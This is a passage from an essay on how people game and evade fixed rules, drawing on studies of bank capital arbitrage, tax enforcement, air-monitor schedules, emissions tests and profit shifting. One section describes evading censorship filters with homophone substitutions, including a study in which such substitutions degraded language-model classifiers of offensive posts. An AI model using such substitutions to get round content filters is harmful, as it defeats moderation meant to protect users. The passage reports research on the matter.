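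Banks found a similar opportunity in the first Basel accord, a 1988 agreement on how much capital international banks must have. Capital, which is mainly shareholders' money, absorbs losses before depositors suffer. The accord required capital of at least 8% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk, but its risk categories were broad. Ordinary business loans all had a weight of 100%, so a bank needed £8 million of capital against £100 million of loans to businesses, however likely they were to repay.

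The simplest response was to lend to riskier borrowers. *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour*, a 1999 working paper from the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision, calls this "cherry-picking". A bank could replace loans rated BBB with riskier ones rated BB and earn more interest without needing extra capital, because its official capital ratio would stay the same.

Securitisation gave banks a more efficient method. The bank sells a pool of loans to a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, which pays for them by selling securities to investors. To make the securities attractive, the bank promises to cover the first losses. Suppose that losses on a £100 million pool of good loans almost never exceed £3 million, and that the bank promises to cover that much. It still bears nearly all the risk. The capital it needs depends on the legal form, as one can calculate from the American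 rules that the paper describes:

| What the bank does | Losses the bank covers | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the loans | All | £8 million |
| Makes the loans, sells them and covers the first losses | Up to £3 million | £3 million |
| Has the vehicle make the loans, and covers the first losses | Up to £3 million | £0.24 million |
| Offers investors early repayment terms in place of a guarantee | No formal cover, but similar in effect | As little as zero |

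In the second row, the bank had to hold a pound of capital for every pound of losses it promised to cover. In the third, the bank had never owned the loans, so the same promise counted as a different instrument and required capital of only 8% of its value. Moving from the first row to the second frees £5 million of capital, enough to support another £62.5 million of ordinary loans.

Banks mainly sold the safest part of their business, the senior claims on good loans, for which 8% was far more capital than the risk justified. They remained exposed to the first losses on those loans and kept their weaker loans. The Committee's paper warns that the reported capital ratio of a bank that securitises heavily could be a misleading guide to its condition.

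Federal Reserve staff tried to estimate the scale. In March 1998, securitisation programmes at the ten largest American bank holding companies had more than $200 billion of securities outstanding, excluding those backed by mortgages. This averaged more than 12% of the banks' risk-weighted assets. The estimate omits ordinary cherry-picking, which does not appear in securitisation figures. It may also include deals that banks did for other reasons, since securitisation can provide cheaper or more varied funding. The same paper found no reliable evidence either way on whether capital requirements had led banks to take more risk overall. It is not known how much these well-documented techniques reduced the accord's effect.

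David Jones, an economist at the Federal Reserve, described the same techniques in *Emerging Problems with the Basel Capital Accord* (2000). He pointed out that they could also partly correct the accord's mistakes. A bank that must set aside £8 million against loans that justify only £2 million may otherwise have to abandon safe lending to competitors outside the rules. But banks used these methods where they saved money, and left loans that needed more than 8% capital on the books at 8%.

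Arbitrage also became cheaper because, according to the Committee's paper, financial innovation was dramatically reducing the legal and administrative costs of a deal. New contracts called credit derivatives let banks transfer the risk on business loans more cheaply than through traditional securitisation, and without upsetting their customers. Each such saving weakens a fixed test, as falling book prices did at the school.

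Amending the accord did not always help. From 1997 an amendment allowed lower charges on assets in a bank's trading account. A three-month loan to a first-class company required 8% capital, but the same company's three-month commercial paper, a tradable short-term debt, carried a specific-risk charge of only 0.25% if the bank held it in the trading account. In 1999 it was too early to say whether many banks had used this loophole. Regulators agreed a successor accord with finer risk categories in 2004. A rule that could not be amended would have kept the broad categories, but it would also have avoided the loophole that the amendment created.

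### Changing the word and keeping the meaning

A keyword filter blocks any message that contains a string of characters on its list. The people who write the list want to suppress an idea, but the filter detects only the listed words, so users can express the idea in other words. Chinese internet users made "river crab" a famous joke about censorship because in Chinese it sounds almost like "harmony", the official word for what the censors were protecting.

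In *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions* (2015), Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert took posts that the Chinese platform Weibo had censored and replaced sensitive words with others that sounded alike. The altered posts stayed up three times as long as the originals. In a second experiment, most of the native speakers understood the intended meaning of 99% of the posts. The researchers estimated that Weibo would need 15 more hours of human work a day for each keyword to keep up with the substitutions.

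Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) studied how substitute tags developed in 2.5 million Instagram posts from 2011 to 2014 by communities that promote eating disorders. Instagram had banned searches for some of their tags and put warnings on others. Users switched to altered spellings, which became more complex over time, and participation was 15% to 30% higher in the communities that used them. Some of the added complexity may have been a response to new restrictions, since Instagram could restrict new spellings as they appeared. If the list of restricted tags never changed, the first spelling that worked would keep working, and users would have less reason to invent another.

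Altering a word's spelling is now a much less reliable way to evade a filter, because language models can infer the meaning from the rest of the sentence. In 2025, Charles Rollet of TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples, meant for a language model that would flag sensitive material. One example used the proverb "when the tree falls, the monkeys scatter", which describes followers deserting someone who loses power. A keyword list could block that proverb only by blocking everyone who used it.

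Models still make mistakes that users can exploit. *ToxiCloakCN*, by Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024), tested language models on offensive Chinese posts with some words replaced by similar-sounding ones or emoji. The models did significantly worse on the altered posts than on the originals. Newer models may well do better, but a permanent rule would have to name one model and keep it. That model's training would not cover slang invented later, and users would have unlimited time to find phrases it misread.

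## Moving to what the enforcer does not measure

A keyword filter examines every message, but the gate in the lake town doesn't record how many trips a boat makes or how much fish it lands. A fisherman who keeps his boat under eight metres can therefore start going out twice a day without disguising anything.

Automation makes punishment nearly certain for whatever the enforcer does observe. The standard economic model of tax evasion, which Allingham and Sandmo published in 1972, shows how much difference this makes. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, start from a version in which the tax office catches a cheat with probability p and then collects the tax plus a penalty of θ times the tax. Someone who cares only about the average outcome gains, for each £1 of tax he hides,

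1 − p(1 + θ).

If the office audits one return in fifty and the penalty equals the tax, hiding £1 of tax gains 96 pence on average. If a computer compares every return with employers' records, the chance of being caught rises to nearly 1 for wages, and hiding £1 of tax loses about £1. A plumber with a part-time job then has every reason to declare his wages, but he has as much reason as before to hide his income from cash repairs, where the chance of being caught is still one in fifty.

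### Sweeping the square and clearing the drains

Better enforcement of one thing can also make people do worse at another. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in 1991 with the multitask model, in which one person does several tasks and an employer can measure only some of them.

Suppose a council employs a caretaker to sweep the square and clear the drains. A camera records his hours in the square, but nobody can tell how long he spends on the drains. He takes pride in the town, and an hour of either job is worth £6 to him. Work also tires him. The next hour of sweeping costs him £1 for every hour he has already swept that week and 50 pence for every hour he has spent on the drains. The next hour on the drains costs £1 for every hour already spent there and 50 pence for every hour of sweeping. If he sweeps for s hours, clears drains for d hours and gets a bonus of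 £b for each hour of sweeping, he keeps working until

6 + b = s + d/2 and 6 = d + s/2.

| Bonus per hour of sweeping | Hours of sweeping | Hours on the drains |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | 4 | 4 |
| £3 | 8 | 2 |
| £6 | 12 | 0 |

For every two extra hours of sweeping, the town loses an hour of work on the drains. If an hour on the drains is worth more than twice as much to the town as an hour of sweeping, the bonus does harm, even though the camera works perfectly and the square is cleaner than before. A fine for too little sweeping would have a similar effect. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better to pay a flat wage than to reward only the part of a job he can measure.

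The bonus does harm because the two jobs compete for the caretaker's energy. If sweeping did not make clearing drains more tiring for him, a £3 bonus would raise his sweeping from six hours to nine and leave his work on the drains at six. A council that sees the drains overflow can cancel the bonus, unless it has fixed the bonus permanently.

### Income that somebody else reports

Audits in Denmark found hardly any evasion of tax on income that third parties, such as employers and banks, had already reported to the tax authority, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayers themselves reported. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) analysed these audits, which were part of an experiment with a representative sample of over 40,000 income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and deliberately left the rest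 unaudited.

The contrast suggests that Danes declared their wages largely because they could not hide them. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of third-party reporting, since people with a lot of self-reported income, such as the self-employed, may differ from employees in other ways. Auditors can miss cash that leaves no trace, so the true gap may be larger.

Third-party reporting works when the third party has no reason to lie. An employer usually deducts wages from its own taxable profit, so it wants the tax office to know about them. If the employer and the worker agree on unreported cash wages, the tax office's computer has no employer report to compare with the worker's return.

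### Ecuador's missing revenue

Ecuador's tax authority tried the same method on companies. Firms that wanted to deduct their purchases from value added tax had to list what they bought from each supplier. The authority could estimate a firm's sales by adding up its customers' lists, and it also had data on exports and card payments. In 2011 and 2012 it emailed almost 8,000 firms whose declared revenue for 2008, 2009 or 2010 was below the estimate, and asked them to correct their returns. Those years were over, so firms could change only what they reported.

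Carrillo and colleagues found that most firms did nothing. Between 11% and 19% filed an amended return, depending on the year. Some emails never arrived, and the threat of a penalty was not credible because the authority could prosecute a firm for ignoring a notice only if an official had delivered it by hand.

In its notices about 2008, the tax authority did not tell firms how much revenue was missing. Firms that raised their declared revenue in response raised it by an average of 36 cents for each missing dollar. In its notices for the next two years, the authority included its figure, and the increase was 93 cents per missing dollar. More than a third of the firms that amended their returns matched the authority's figure exactly. But firms also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue, so their taxable profit rose by less than 4 cents per missing dollar.

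Suppose a firm has revenue of $1 million, costs of $900,000 and a true profit of $100,000. Auditors look for suspiciously low profit rates, so it declares revenue of $200,000 and costs of $180,000, which keeps its profit rate at 10%. The tax authority then finds evidence of $500,000 in sales. The firm raises its declared revenue to $500,000 and its declared costs to $468,000, so its declared profit rises only from $20,000 to $32,000. In Ecuador, 15% of profit went to employees and the rest was taxed at 25%, so the firm would owe another $2,550 in tax. If it had left its declared costs at $180,000, it would have owed another $63,750. All the costs it now claims could be genuine, and it would still be hiding $68,000 of profit.

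Some of the new costs may therefore have been real ones that firms had left out to look small. Carrillo and colleagues think it unlikely that firms were mostly correcting honest mistakes. Of the firms that raised their revenue, 38% had originally declared none, and the item that firms adjusted most often was "Other Administrative Costs", which is hard to verify. They connect the result to Holmström and Milgrom's model, because closer monitoring of revenue led to more misreporting of costs. If the firms that filed amendments had matched the authority's revenue figures and changed nothing else, they would have owed about $23 million more in tax, but the notices raised about $2 million.

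Inventing a cost is evasion rather than gaming, but an enforcer that compares only revenue figures cannot tell invented costs from real ones, so reporting either is equally safe.

### Cleaner air one day in six

Many American air monitors run only one day in six, and for years the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the dates in advance. Under the Clean Air Act, a county whose monitors record too much pollution faces costly controls on its factories and may lose federal money for roads. The EPA estimated in 1993 that running a site daily cost about $41,000 a year, compared with $21,000 for one day in six.

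Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings to track pollution on the five days in every six when it was not monitored. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 each morning and measures how much particles in the air dim the sunlight. In the areas around 1,193 monitoring sites, from 2001 to 2013, pollution was roughly level over the five unmonitored days and dropped on the sixth. On average it was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the usual weekday-weekend difference. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's fine-particle pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and it nearly disappeared when the air had recently been good.

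It is hard to think of anything else that follows a six-day cycle, and Zou found no gap around monitors that ran every day. At 490 sites that stopped monitoring, the gap disappeared because pollution rose on the days that used to be monitored. Counties had apparently been reducing pollution on the monitored day without moving it to the other five, so the rule did some good, though mostly on days when monitors were running.

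Local governments seem to have contributed to the gap between monitored and unmonitored days. When officials expect bad air, they can issue an alert asking residents to drive less and save energy, and they were 10% more likely to do so on a monitored day. That difference accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 alerts Zou examined, so alerts cannot explain much of the gap. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers. That industry is dirty and often runs below capacity, so its plants may find it easier to cut back for a day.

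Even a modest gap between monitored and unmonitored days can decide whether a county near the limit passes. Suppose the air is 7% dirtier on the five unmonitored days. If the monitor records an average of 14.5 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre, the true average is about 15.3. The county passes even though its true average is above 15, the limit at the time.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) also found dirtier air when some monitors were off. At sites that ran one day in three, where Zou had found no significant gap, fine-particle pollution was about 9% higher on days when the monitors were off. Of the sites with worse air on those days, 18% would have gone from meeting the air standards to failing them if the gap had been counted. The inspectors found no signs of malicious behaviour at any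 specific site. They recommended that the EPA restrict access to the monitoring calendar, which it has done.

They also found pollution about 4% higher when some daily monitors were off. A published calendar cannot explain this, because daily monitors have no scheduled days off. Smoke or a storm might dirty the air and also stop a monitor. Or officials might switch it off when they expect a bad day, since state and local agencies run these monitors and their own areas face the consequences of a bad result. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) developed a statistical test for such strategic shutdowns.

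### Banks that estimate their own risk

The first Basel accord required banks to hold the same capital against safe and risky business loans, and banks exploited this. Its successor, which Germany introduced in 2007, let a bank use its own models to estimate the chance that each borrower would default within a year, and required more capital when the estimate was higher. These estimates were much closer to what regulators cared about than a single category for all businesses, but banks now produced the estimates themselves and saved money when they were lower.

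To get a model approved, a bank had to show supervisors that it had used the model internally for at least three years. It then had to check the model against actual defaults every year. Supervisors approved models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under the new system and others still under the flat charge, and it reported default estimates for both.

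Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this overlap to test whether banks estimated risk honestly. Of the 1,603 German banks in their data, 45 large ones adopted the new system. Sometimes two of them lent to the same firm in the same year, one under the new system and the other still under the flat charge. Both estimated the firm's chance of default, but only the first bank's capital requirement depended on its estimate. Estimates under the new system were 22% to 29% lower. If the second bank put the chance of default at 0.38%, the median in the data, the first would typically put it between 0.27% and 0.30%.

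Loans with lower default estimates had similar or higher losses and interest rates, which suggests that the banks knew about the risk. Banks understated the risk most where doing so saved the most capital. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

Behn and colleagues say their paper is not about outright fraud. When an existing loan moved to the new system, the bank's estimate of its default risk did not change significantly, but the estimates for new loans were less accurate. In 2010, banks underestimated default rates by about one percentage point more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before it. One possible reason is that much of what a bank knows about a customer never appears in the accounts. A loan officer who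 hears that a firm is about to lose its biggest contract has less reason to record the news if doing so would raise the bank's capital requirement.

A supervisor would struggle to prove that any one estimate was too low. Suppose a bank has 1,000 borrowers and gives each a 0.3% chance of default, when the true chance is 0.4%. The bank expects three defaults a year when it should expect four. Luck often moves the number by two in either direction, so a year with four defaults wouldn't prove that the estimate was too low. A bigger portfolio would give clearer evidence, but many banks had more than 100 models, and a recession can make even a model built in good faith look wrong.

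### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised laboratory emissions tests. The software ran the emission controls properly during a test and reduced them on the road, so the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides there. Zou notes the resemblance to the air monitors, since in both cases pollution was lower than normal while it was being measured.

Volkswagen's cars met the limit on exhaust emissions during the test. If that limit were the whole rule, Volkswagen would have been gaming it. But American law also banned defeat devices, meaning equipment that weakens a car's emission controls in normal driving. Volkswagen broke that ban and concealed the breach, so it was evading the law. A manufacturer that openly tuned its engines to run cleanest at the speeds used in the test would have been gaming the rule, and the gap between laboratory and road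 emissions did grow over the years.

A laboratory test cannot enforce a ban on defeat devices, because a car with such a device passes the test. An automatic enforcer that applied only the test would have kept approving Volkswagen's cars. The deception came to light after independent researchers measured the exhaust of cars on the road.

### What wider surveillance would add

Automatic enforcement holds up best when an independent party supplies the data and the measured quantity is close to the rule's purpose. Danish wages met both conditions. Ecuador had independent figures for revenue, but it was trying to tax profit. German supervisors asked for the right quantity, but the banks that reported it gained by understating it. The American monitors measured the right quantity, but only on one day in six, and the agencies that ran them had a stake in the result. Four studies from such different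 settings cannot prove a general law, and Ecuador's weak powers of prosecution would have hampered enforcement even with a perfect measure. But in each of the three failures, people exploited the lack of a condition that Denmark met.

Independent data may also become scarcer. If a tax permanently depends on what customers report, firms have a lasting reason to prefer customers who don't report. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that Ecuadorian firms might try to leave fewer records with third parties.

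Wider surveillance would satisfy the two conditions more often. Continuous monitoring leaves no unmonitored days, and if every supplier reported its sales, Ecuadorian firms would have fewer ways to hide invented costs. The lake town's council could film every boat all day and weigh every fish, but a permanent rule based only on hull length would not use that information. For a fixed rule to benefit from better data later, its makers would have to provide for those data before they existed.

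Surveillance also has trouble establishing value, intent and how well a rule works, because no instrument records them directly. Tax offices could have watched every royalty payment from Google's Irish company without learning what the technology was worth, because the group did not sell it on an open market. A bank's files may show that a loan officer left out bad news about a customer, but not whether she forgot it or wanted to save capital. A camera on a fishing boat cannot record how well a rule works, because that depends on how many fish the boats would have caught without it.

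An enforcer can try to infer such facts from prices, emails and past catches. But the people under the rule set many of the prices and write the emails, and once they know what the enforcer looks for, they can word the emails accordingly.

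## How gaming spreads and whether it accumulates

The solicitor who noticed that a 999-year lease is almost as good as owning a house could not cost the town much by himself. Suppose that drafting the first lease takes £5,000 of his time. No single buyer would pay that to avoid a £1,000 charge, but a developer who sells 40 houses a year would, because his buyers save £40,000 between them and he can raise his prices. The solicitor can then sell the same lease to others for £600. A rival copies the text from the public register and charges £200. After a few years every estate agent keeps a stack of the forms, and buyers sign them without knowing that the council meant to tax house buyers.

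The inventor of a loophole pays to discover it once, and each copy costs less than the last. This one saves the developer's buyers £40,000 a year. If the council could amend its rule, it might close the loophole within two years, and the buyers would save only £80,000. Because the rule is fixed, the savings continue for as long as he builds houses, so it is worth spending far more to find the loophole. A fixed rule also removes a reason for secrecy. People who use a loophole in an ordinary tax keep quiet because publicity may bring an amendment, but this solicitor can advertise in the local paper. Advertising also helps his rivals, which reduces what he earns from the idea.

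A known method can also go almost unused for years until it becomes worth the trouble. American law used to cap the interest banks could pay on savings accounts at a little over 5%. Money-market funds were not banks, so they could pool savers' money and pay market rates. The Heritage Foundation's *The Case for Banking Deregulation*, which argued for abolishing the caps, reports that these funds grew from $4 billion in 1978 to $185 billion at the end of 1981. Falling start-up costs helped, but the same gap in the rule had also become much more valuable, because inflation had risen well above the cap and savers lost money by staying with their banks.

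### Kane's regulatory dialectic

The American economist Edward Kane saw such episodes as one stage of a cycle he called the regulatory dialectic. In *Loose Ends in Capital Regulation* (2011), he describes it in terms borrowed from Hegel. Regulation is the thesis, avoidance and lobbying are the antithesis, and re-regulation is the synthesis, which becomes the next thesis.

American checking accounts went through the whole cycle. In 1933, when banks had a legal monopoly over these accounts, Congress fixed the interest on them at zero. Savings banks later began offering NOW accounts, which were savings accounts that paid interest and let customers pay bills by written order, much as they would by cheque. In 1980 Congress largely gave in and authorised NOW accounts throughout the country. The magazine Regulation (1981) described the law as marking the almost total collapse of the banks' control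 over checking.

In *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, Kane (1981) hypothesises that bank managers adapt more efficiently than the managers of the agencies that supervise them. When the world changes quickly and becomes harder to predict, banks respond sooner and agencies later, and innovation can overwhelm the traditional rules.

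If nobody can amend the rule, the cycle stops at avoidance. The ban on interest would still be in force and would apply to whatever money people had not yet moved. But banks would have no reason to lobby for exemptions, which Kane counts as part of the antithesis. Kane's dialectic can't be used to predict how many more ways around the old wording people would find.

### Do loopholes run out?

A simple model helps to separate the possibilities. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a rule contains N loopholes on the day it takes effect, and that people find each one at a rate of r a year. After t years N·e^(−rt) of them remain undiscovered, so the number found is

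N(1 − e^(−rt)).

With N = 10 and r = 0.1, people know of about six loopholes after ten years and nearly nine after twenty. Nobody closes any loopholes, but the number known levels off because few are left to find.

Now let a changing world add m new loopholes a year, which people also find at rate r. When the lake town's council wrote its limit on hull length, nobody could have sent a net across the lake by drone. Once somebody can, the rule has a gap that was not there before. The number found then becomes

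N(1 − e^(−rt)) + m[t − (1 − e^(−rt))/r],

which goes on rising, eventually by m a year. If legislators close known loopholes at a rate of d a year, the number known and still open settles near m/d instead. The table takes m as 0.5, or one new loophole every two years, and d as 0.25.

| Years | No new loopholes, none closed | New loopholes, none closed | New loopholes, known ones closed |
|---|---|---|---|
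| 10 | 6.3 | 8.2 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 14.3 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 30.0 | 2.0 |

Whether a fixed rule keeps decaying therefore depends mainly on m. AI might raise r, but that would only make the first column reach its limit of ten sooner. At r = 0.5, people would find about 9.5 of the ten loopholes within six years.

The damage to a rule depends on how much each loophole weakens it, as well as on the number of loopholes. Suppose each loophole that people find removes 2% of whatever effect the rule still has. Then H, the share of the original effect that has been lost, is 18% after ten loopholes and stays there if no more are found. If people keep finding them, H reaches 45% after thirty and continues to rise. If each loophole removes 20%, the first ten remove 89% of the original effect, so later ones make little difference. In practice, people probably look first where the most money is, so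 early discoveries may do more harm than later ones.

Loopholes can also close without an amendment to the rule being gamed. The 999-year lease stops being useful if banks refuse to lend on leases. The Double Irish tax scheme ended because Ireland changed its law, which protected other countries' revenue even if they had not changed their own laws. So d can be above zero even for a fixed rule, although the people who depend on the rule do not control d.

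Kane's *Regulatory Competition and the “Generic” Financial-Services Firm* (1991) gives a reason to expect a high m in finance. It argues that technology, more than any change in regulation, broke down the old boundaries between financial markets. New cases will keep arising under a rule whose terms depend on how people store and move money, whereas far fewer have arisen under Hart's example of a rule against killing.

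### Old flaws in stable software

Software offers a partial test of the idea that flaws run out, because hackers search programs for gaps much as tax planners search a tax code. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied fifteen versions of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers pay unusual attention to security, over seven and a half years. In the latest version, 61% of the lines of code had not changed since before the study period began.

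Researchers reported flaws in this old code less and less often, as the model predicts when m is zero. But the decline was slow, and the median old flaw survived for at least 2.6 years after the study began. In the model, half the loopholes are found after (ln 2)/r years, so a median of 2.6 years would mean an r of about 0.27, and people would find 93% of the flaws within a decade. The true rate is probably lower, since the median leaves out flaws that are still undiscovered.

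Fewer reports could also mean that researchers had lost interest in the old code. Of the flaws reported during the study, 62% were already in the code at its start, and later changes introduced the other 38%. OpenBSD's developers chose those changes. The makers of a fixed rule can leave its text alone, but other people can still change the conditions it applies to.

### Second cars and altered scores

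A rule can also lose its effect over time even when people have only one way around it and understood it from the start. In November 1989 Mexico City banned most cars from the roads on one weekday each week, set by the last digit of the number plate. If nobody had adapted, the ban would have kept up to a fifth of these cars at home each weekday. A family could get around it by buying a second car whose plate was banned on a different day. The family could then drive every day, and on most days it could use both cars.

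Lucas Davis, in *The Effect of Driving Restrictions on Air Quality in Mexico City* (2008), found no evidence that the ban had reduced any pollutant he examined. Other records suggested that it had increased the number of vehicles in circulation and shifted the mix towards dirtier ones. Francisco Gallego, Juan-Pablo Montero and Christian Salas, in *The Effect of Transport Policies on Car Use* (2013), used hourly readings of carbon monoxide, which comes mainly from exhausts, to separate the early response from the later one. Carbon monoxide fell at first and later rose above the level they would have expected without the ban.

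On the second account, the ban ended up adding to the pollution it was meant to reduce, so H passed 100% within a fairly short time. Families needed no new loophole, only time to find the money and the car. Once everyone who wanted a second car had bought one, this source could add no more damage. The longer the period, the harder it is to separate these purchases from those that people in a growing city would have made anyway.

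In Colombia, poverty scores began to show signs of gaming when people learned the formula behind them. From the mid-1990s the government used household interviews to give families a score between 0 and 100, and in towns a score of 47 or below made a family eligible for many social programmes. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover tracked the scores over several years in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011). They found that at about the time the government released the formula to local officials, a sharp drop in the number of families appeared exactly at the threshold, with too many families just below it.

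Local officials took part in this. Even before the release, some politicians had timed the interviews around elections. The drop at the threshold was also larger where mayoral races were closer. Much of what Camacho and Conover describe is therefore evasion, with help from the people who were supposed to apply the rule. An incorruptible enforcer would have refused to alter the answers, though families could still have lied to it.

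In the model, the Colombian case is a jump in r. The threshold already existed, but officials suddenly learned which answers would bring a family below it. Secrecy can delay that discovery, but a permanent rule gives people unlimited time to compare accepted and rejected cases and work out the formula.

### Fuel use in the laboratory and on the road

European carmakers worked for about two decades under an emissions test that hardly changed, the New European Driving Cycle. A professional driver took the car through a set series of speeds on a kind of treadmill while the laboratory measured its exhaust. Regulators last amended the test in the 1990s and began to replace it in 2017. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) compared the test's results with the fuel that about 1.3 million cars used on the road in eight countries. Carbon dioxide emissions on the road were about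 8% above the official figure for cars new in 2001 and 39% above it for cars new in 2017.

The official average fell by 51 grams per kilometre over the same period, from 170 to 119. Adding the gap gives roughly 184 grams on the road at the start and 165 at the end, so actual emissions fell by about 18 grams.

The test left carmakers a good deal of room to game it. Laboratories simulated air and rolling resistance with values the manufacturer submitted, and independent testers measured higher values. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) draws on press and industry accounts of firms taping over seams in the bodywork, removing the side mirrors and over-inflating the tyres. Several studies cited by Tietge and colleagues attribute most of the growth in the gap to such practices. The rest has more innocent causes. For example, air conditioning became almost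 universal over these years, but laboratories ran the test with it off.

The gap tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model. That fits known methods spreading slowly, with each firm applying what it had learned when it next released a car.

The rewards for gaming changed during the sixteen years in which the gap between rated and actual fuel consumption grew under an unchanged test, so that growth may not be accumulation. Reynaert and Sallee used fuel-card records from more than 250,000 drivers in the Netherlands, most of them in company cars. Before 2007, no European policy depended directly on the ratings, and the gap was small and fairly stable. In 2007 the EU announced a limit on average emissions, and several countries soon tied their car taxes to the same figures. Carmakers would have faced fines averaging €1,250 a car if they had left their fleets unchanged. By the 2014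 model year the gap exceeded 50%, and Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the improvement since the policy began was false.

Regulators and buyers had already relied on the test for about a decade before firms had more to gain from a good result. Firms may have known long before 2007 that tape and hard tyres would help, but had little reason to use them. If so, most of the rise came from firms having more to gain, as with the money-market funds, and is weak evidence of how often new loopholes appear.

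In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, gaming harmed the environment but left car buyers better off, which gave them less reason to object. Firms avoided the cost of complying honestly, and the resulting fall in car prices was worth more to buyers than the false ratings cost them.

The gap stopped growing after 2015, possibly because carmakers had run out of methods. Three other things could also explain it: the emissions limit applied in full that year, so the pressure on carmakers stopped rising; the Volkswagen scandal broke that September; and a new test was coming.

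### The new test and the plug-in hybrid

The replacement test, the WLTP, immediately recovered much of the lost accuracy. In German drivers' own fuel records for cars registered in 2018, the gap between actual and official fuel use was 30% under the old test and about 8% under the new one (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026, *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*). Since 2021, new cars have also had to carry a meter that records their fuel use, which provides a second series of real-world data.

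| Test and type of car | Source | Gap at the start | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old test, all cars | Fifteen sources in eight countries | 8% (2001) | 39% (2017) |
| New test, without plug-in hybrids | German drivers' records | 8% (2018) | 12% (2023) |
| New test, without plug-in hybrids | Fuel meters across the EU | 18% (2021) | 19% (2023) |
| New test, plug-in hybrids only | Fuel meters across the EU | 265% (2021) | 401% (2023) |

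Comparing the drivers' 8% for 2018 with the meters' 19% for 2023 would make the growth look much steeper than it is in either series. The two series differ partly because the German records come mainly from private cars, while the meters also cover company cars, which tend to burn more fuel than the test predicts.

For ordinary cars, growth in the gap under the new test is slow and uncertain. It appears in the drivers' records to have stopped in 2024. An earlier analysis of the same website's data put the gap at 14% in 2022, so revisions to the estimate are about as large as the trend. The meter figures for 2023 cover only 13% of the cars registered that year, and the gap would be above 22% without a correction for which models are in the sample. Using Dutch fuel-card data, Steinmetz, Onverwagt and Bhoraskar (2025) found in *Real-world fuel consumption and energy consumption of passenger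 cars* that the gap for petrol and diesel cars shrank from 2018 to 2022 and has grown since.

Plug-in hybrids have both an engine and a battery that owners can charge from the mains. Their official emissions figure depends on an assumed share of distance driven on electricity, which increases with the car's electric range. For example, a car might emit 160 grams per kilometre on its engine and nothing on its battery. If the formula assumes 80% electric driving, the official figure is 32 grams, but an owner who seldom charges the car and drives 20% on electricity emits 128. If a bigger battery raises the assumed share to 85%, the official figure drops to 24 grams, while this owner may still emit 128.

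In Europe, the gap between the official and on-road emissions of plug-in hybrids was wider for cars registered in 2024 than for those registered in 2023. In September the European Environment Agency (2026) published meter data for cars registered up to 2024. From these data the campaign group T&E calculates, in *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, that the official average fell from 28 grams to 24 between the two years, while emissions on the road rose from 138 to 145. The data do not reveal whether manufacturers are gaming the test by fitting the battery for the sake of the rating, or whether they expected customers to charge their cars more than they do.

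Plug-in hybrids are the clearest sign in the series that m is above zero. They came onto the market after regulators had last amended the old test, and a Swedish magazine that drove them on ordinary roads found emissions about 255% above the official figures. The drafters of the new test knew about plug-in hybrids and still assumed that drivers would charge them far more than they do. In Díaz and colleagues' data for 2021 to 2023, including plug-in hybrids raises the average gap per car between official and on-road emissions from 18% to 47%. That average exaggerates their effect on total emissions, because the gap for each plug-in hybrid is a percentage of a very low official figure. Even so, official emissions per kilometre for all new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, while their on-road emissions fell by only 15%.

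The EU can amend its formula, and it made one correction in 2025 and is due to make another in 2027. Steinmetz and colleagues estimate that the changes will reduce the gap for plug-in hybrids from about 300% to about 200%. According to T&E, which wants the 2027 correction to go ahead, the carmakers' association is pressing the EU to cancel it. This is the lobbying in Kane's antithesis, and it would be pointless against a fixed rule because the original formula would stay in place regardless.

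### Profits in tax havens since 1975

The longest data series comes from taxes on multinational companies. In *Global Profit Shifting, 1975–2019* (2022), Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimate that the share of multinationals' profits made outside their home countries that ends up in tax havens rose from under 2% in the 1970s to 37% in 2019. The tax lost grew from less than 0.1% of the world's corporate tax revenue to about 10%, partly because multinationals' profits grew much faster than other companies'.

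Governments amended their tax laws throughout this period, closing some loopholes and opening others, so the series cannot show what would have happened under a fixed rule. The estimates for the early decades also rest on much less data than the recent ones. The figures do show that growth can continue for decades even when governments have the power to amend the law. In the model, if a new loophole appears every two years and legislators close only one in twenty of the known loopholes each year, about ten end up open at any time.

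From 2015 to 2019 the share stayed at around 37%, while governments carried out a large international reform. Perhaps the reform closed old methods about as fast as advisers found new ones, or perhaps companies had already moved most of the profit they could move cheaply. If legislators had stopped amending their laws in 2019, the share would have begun to climb again under the first explanation and stayed roughly the same under the second.

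## Rules that could not be amended: interest bans, entailed land and blockchain contracts

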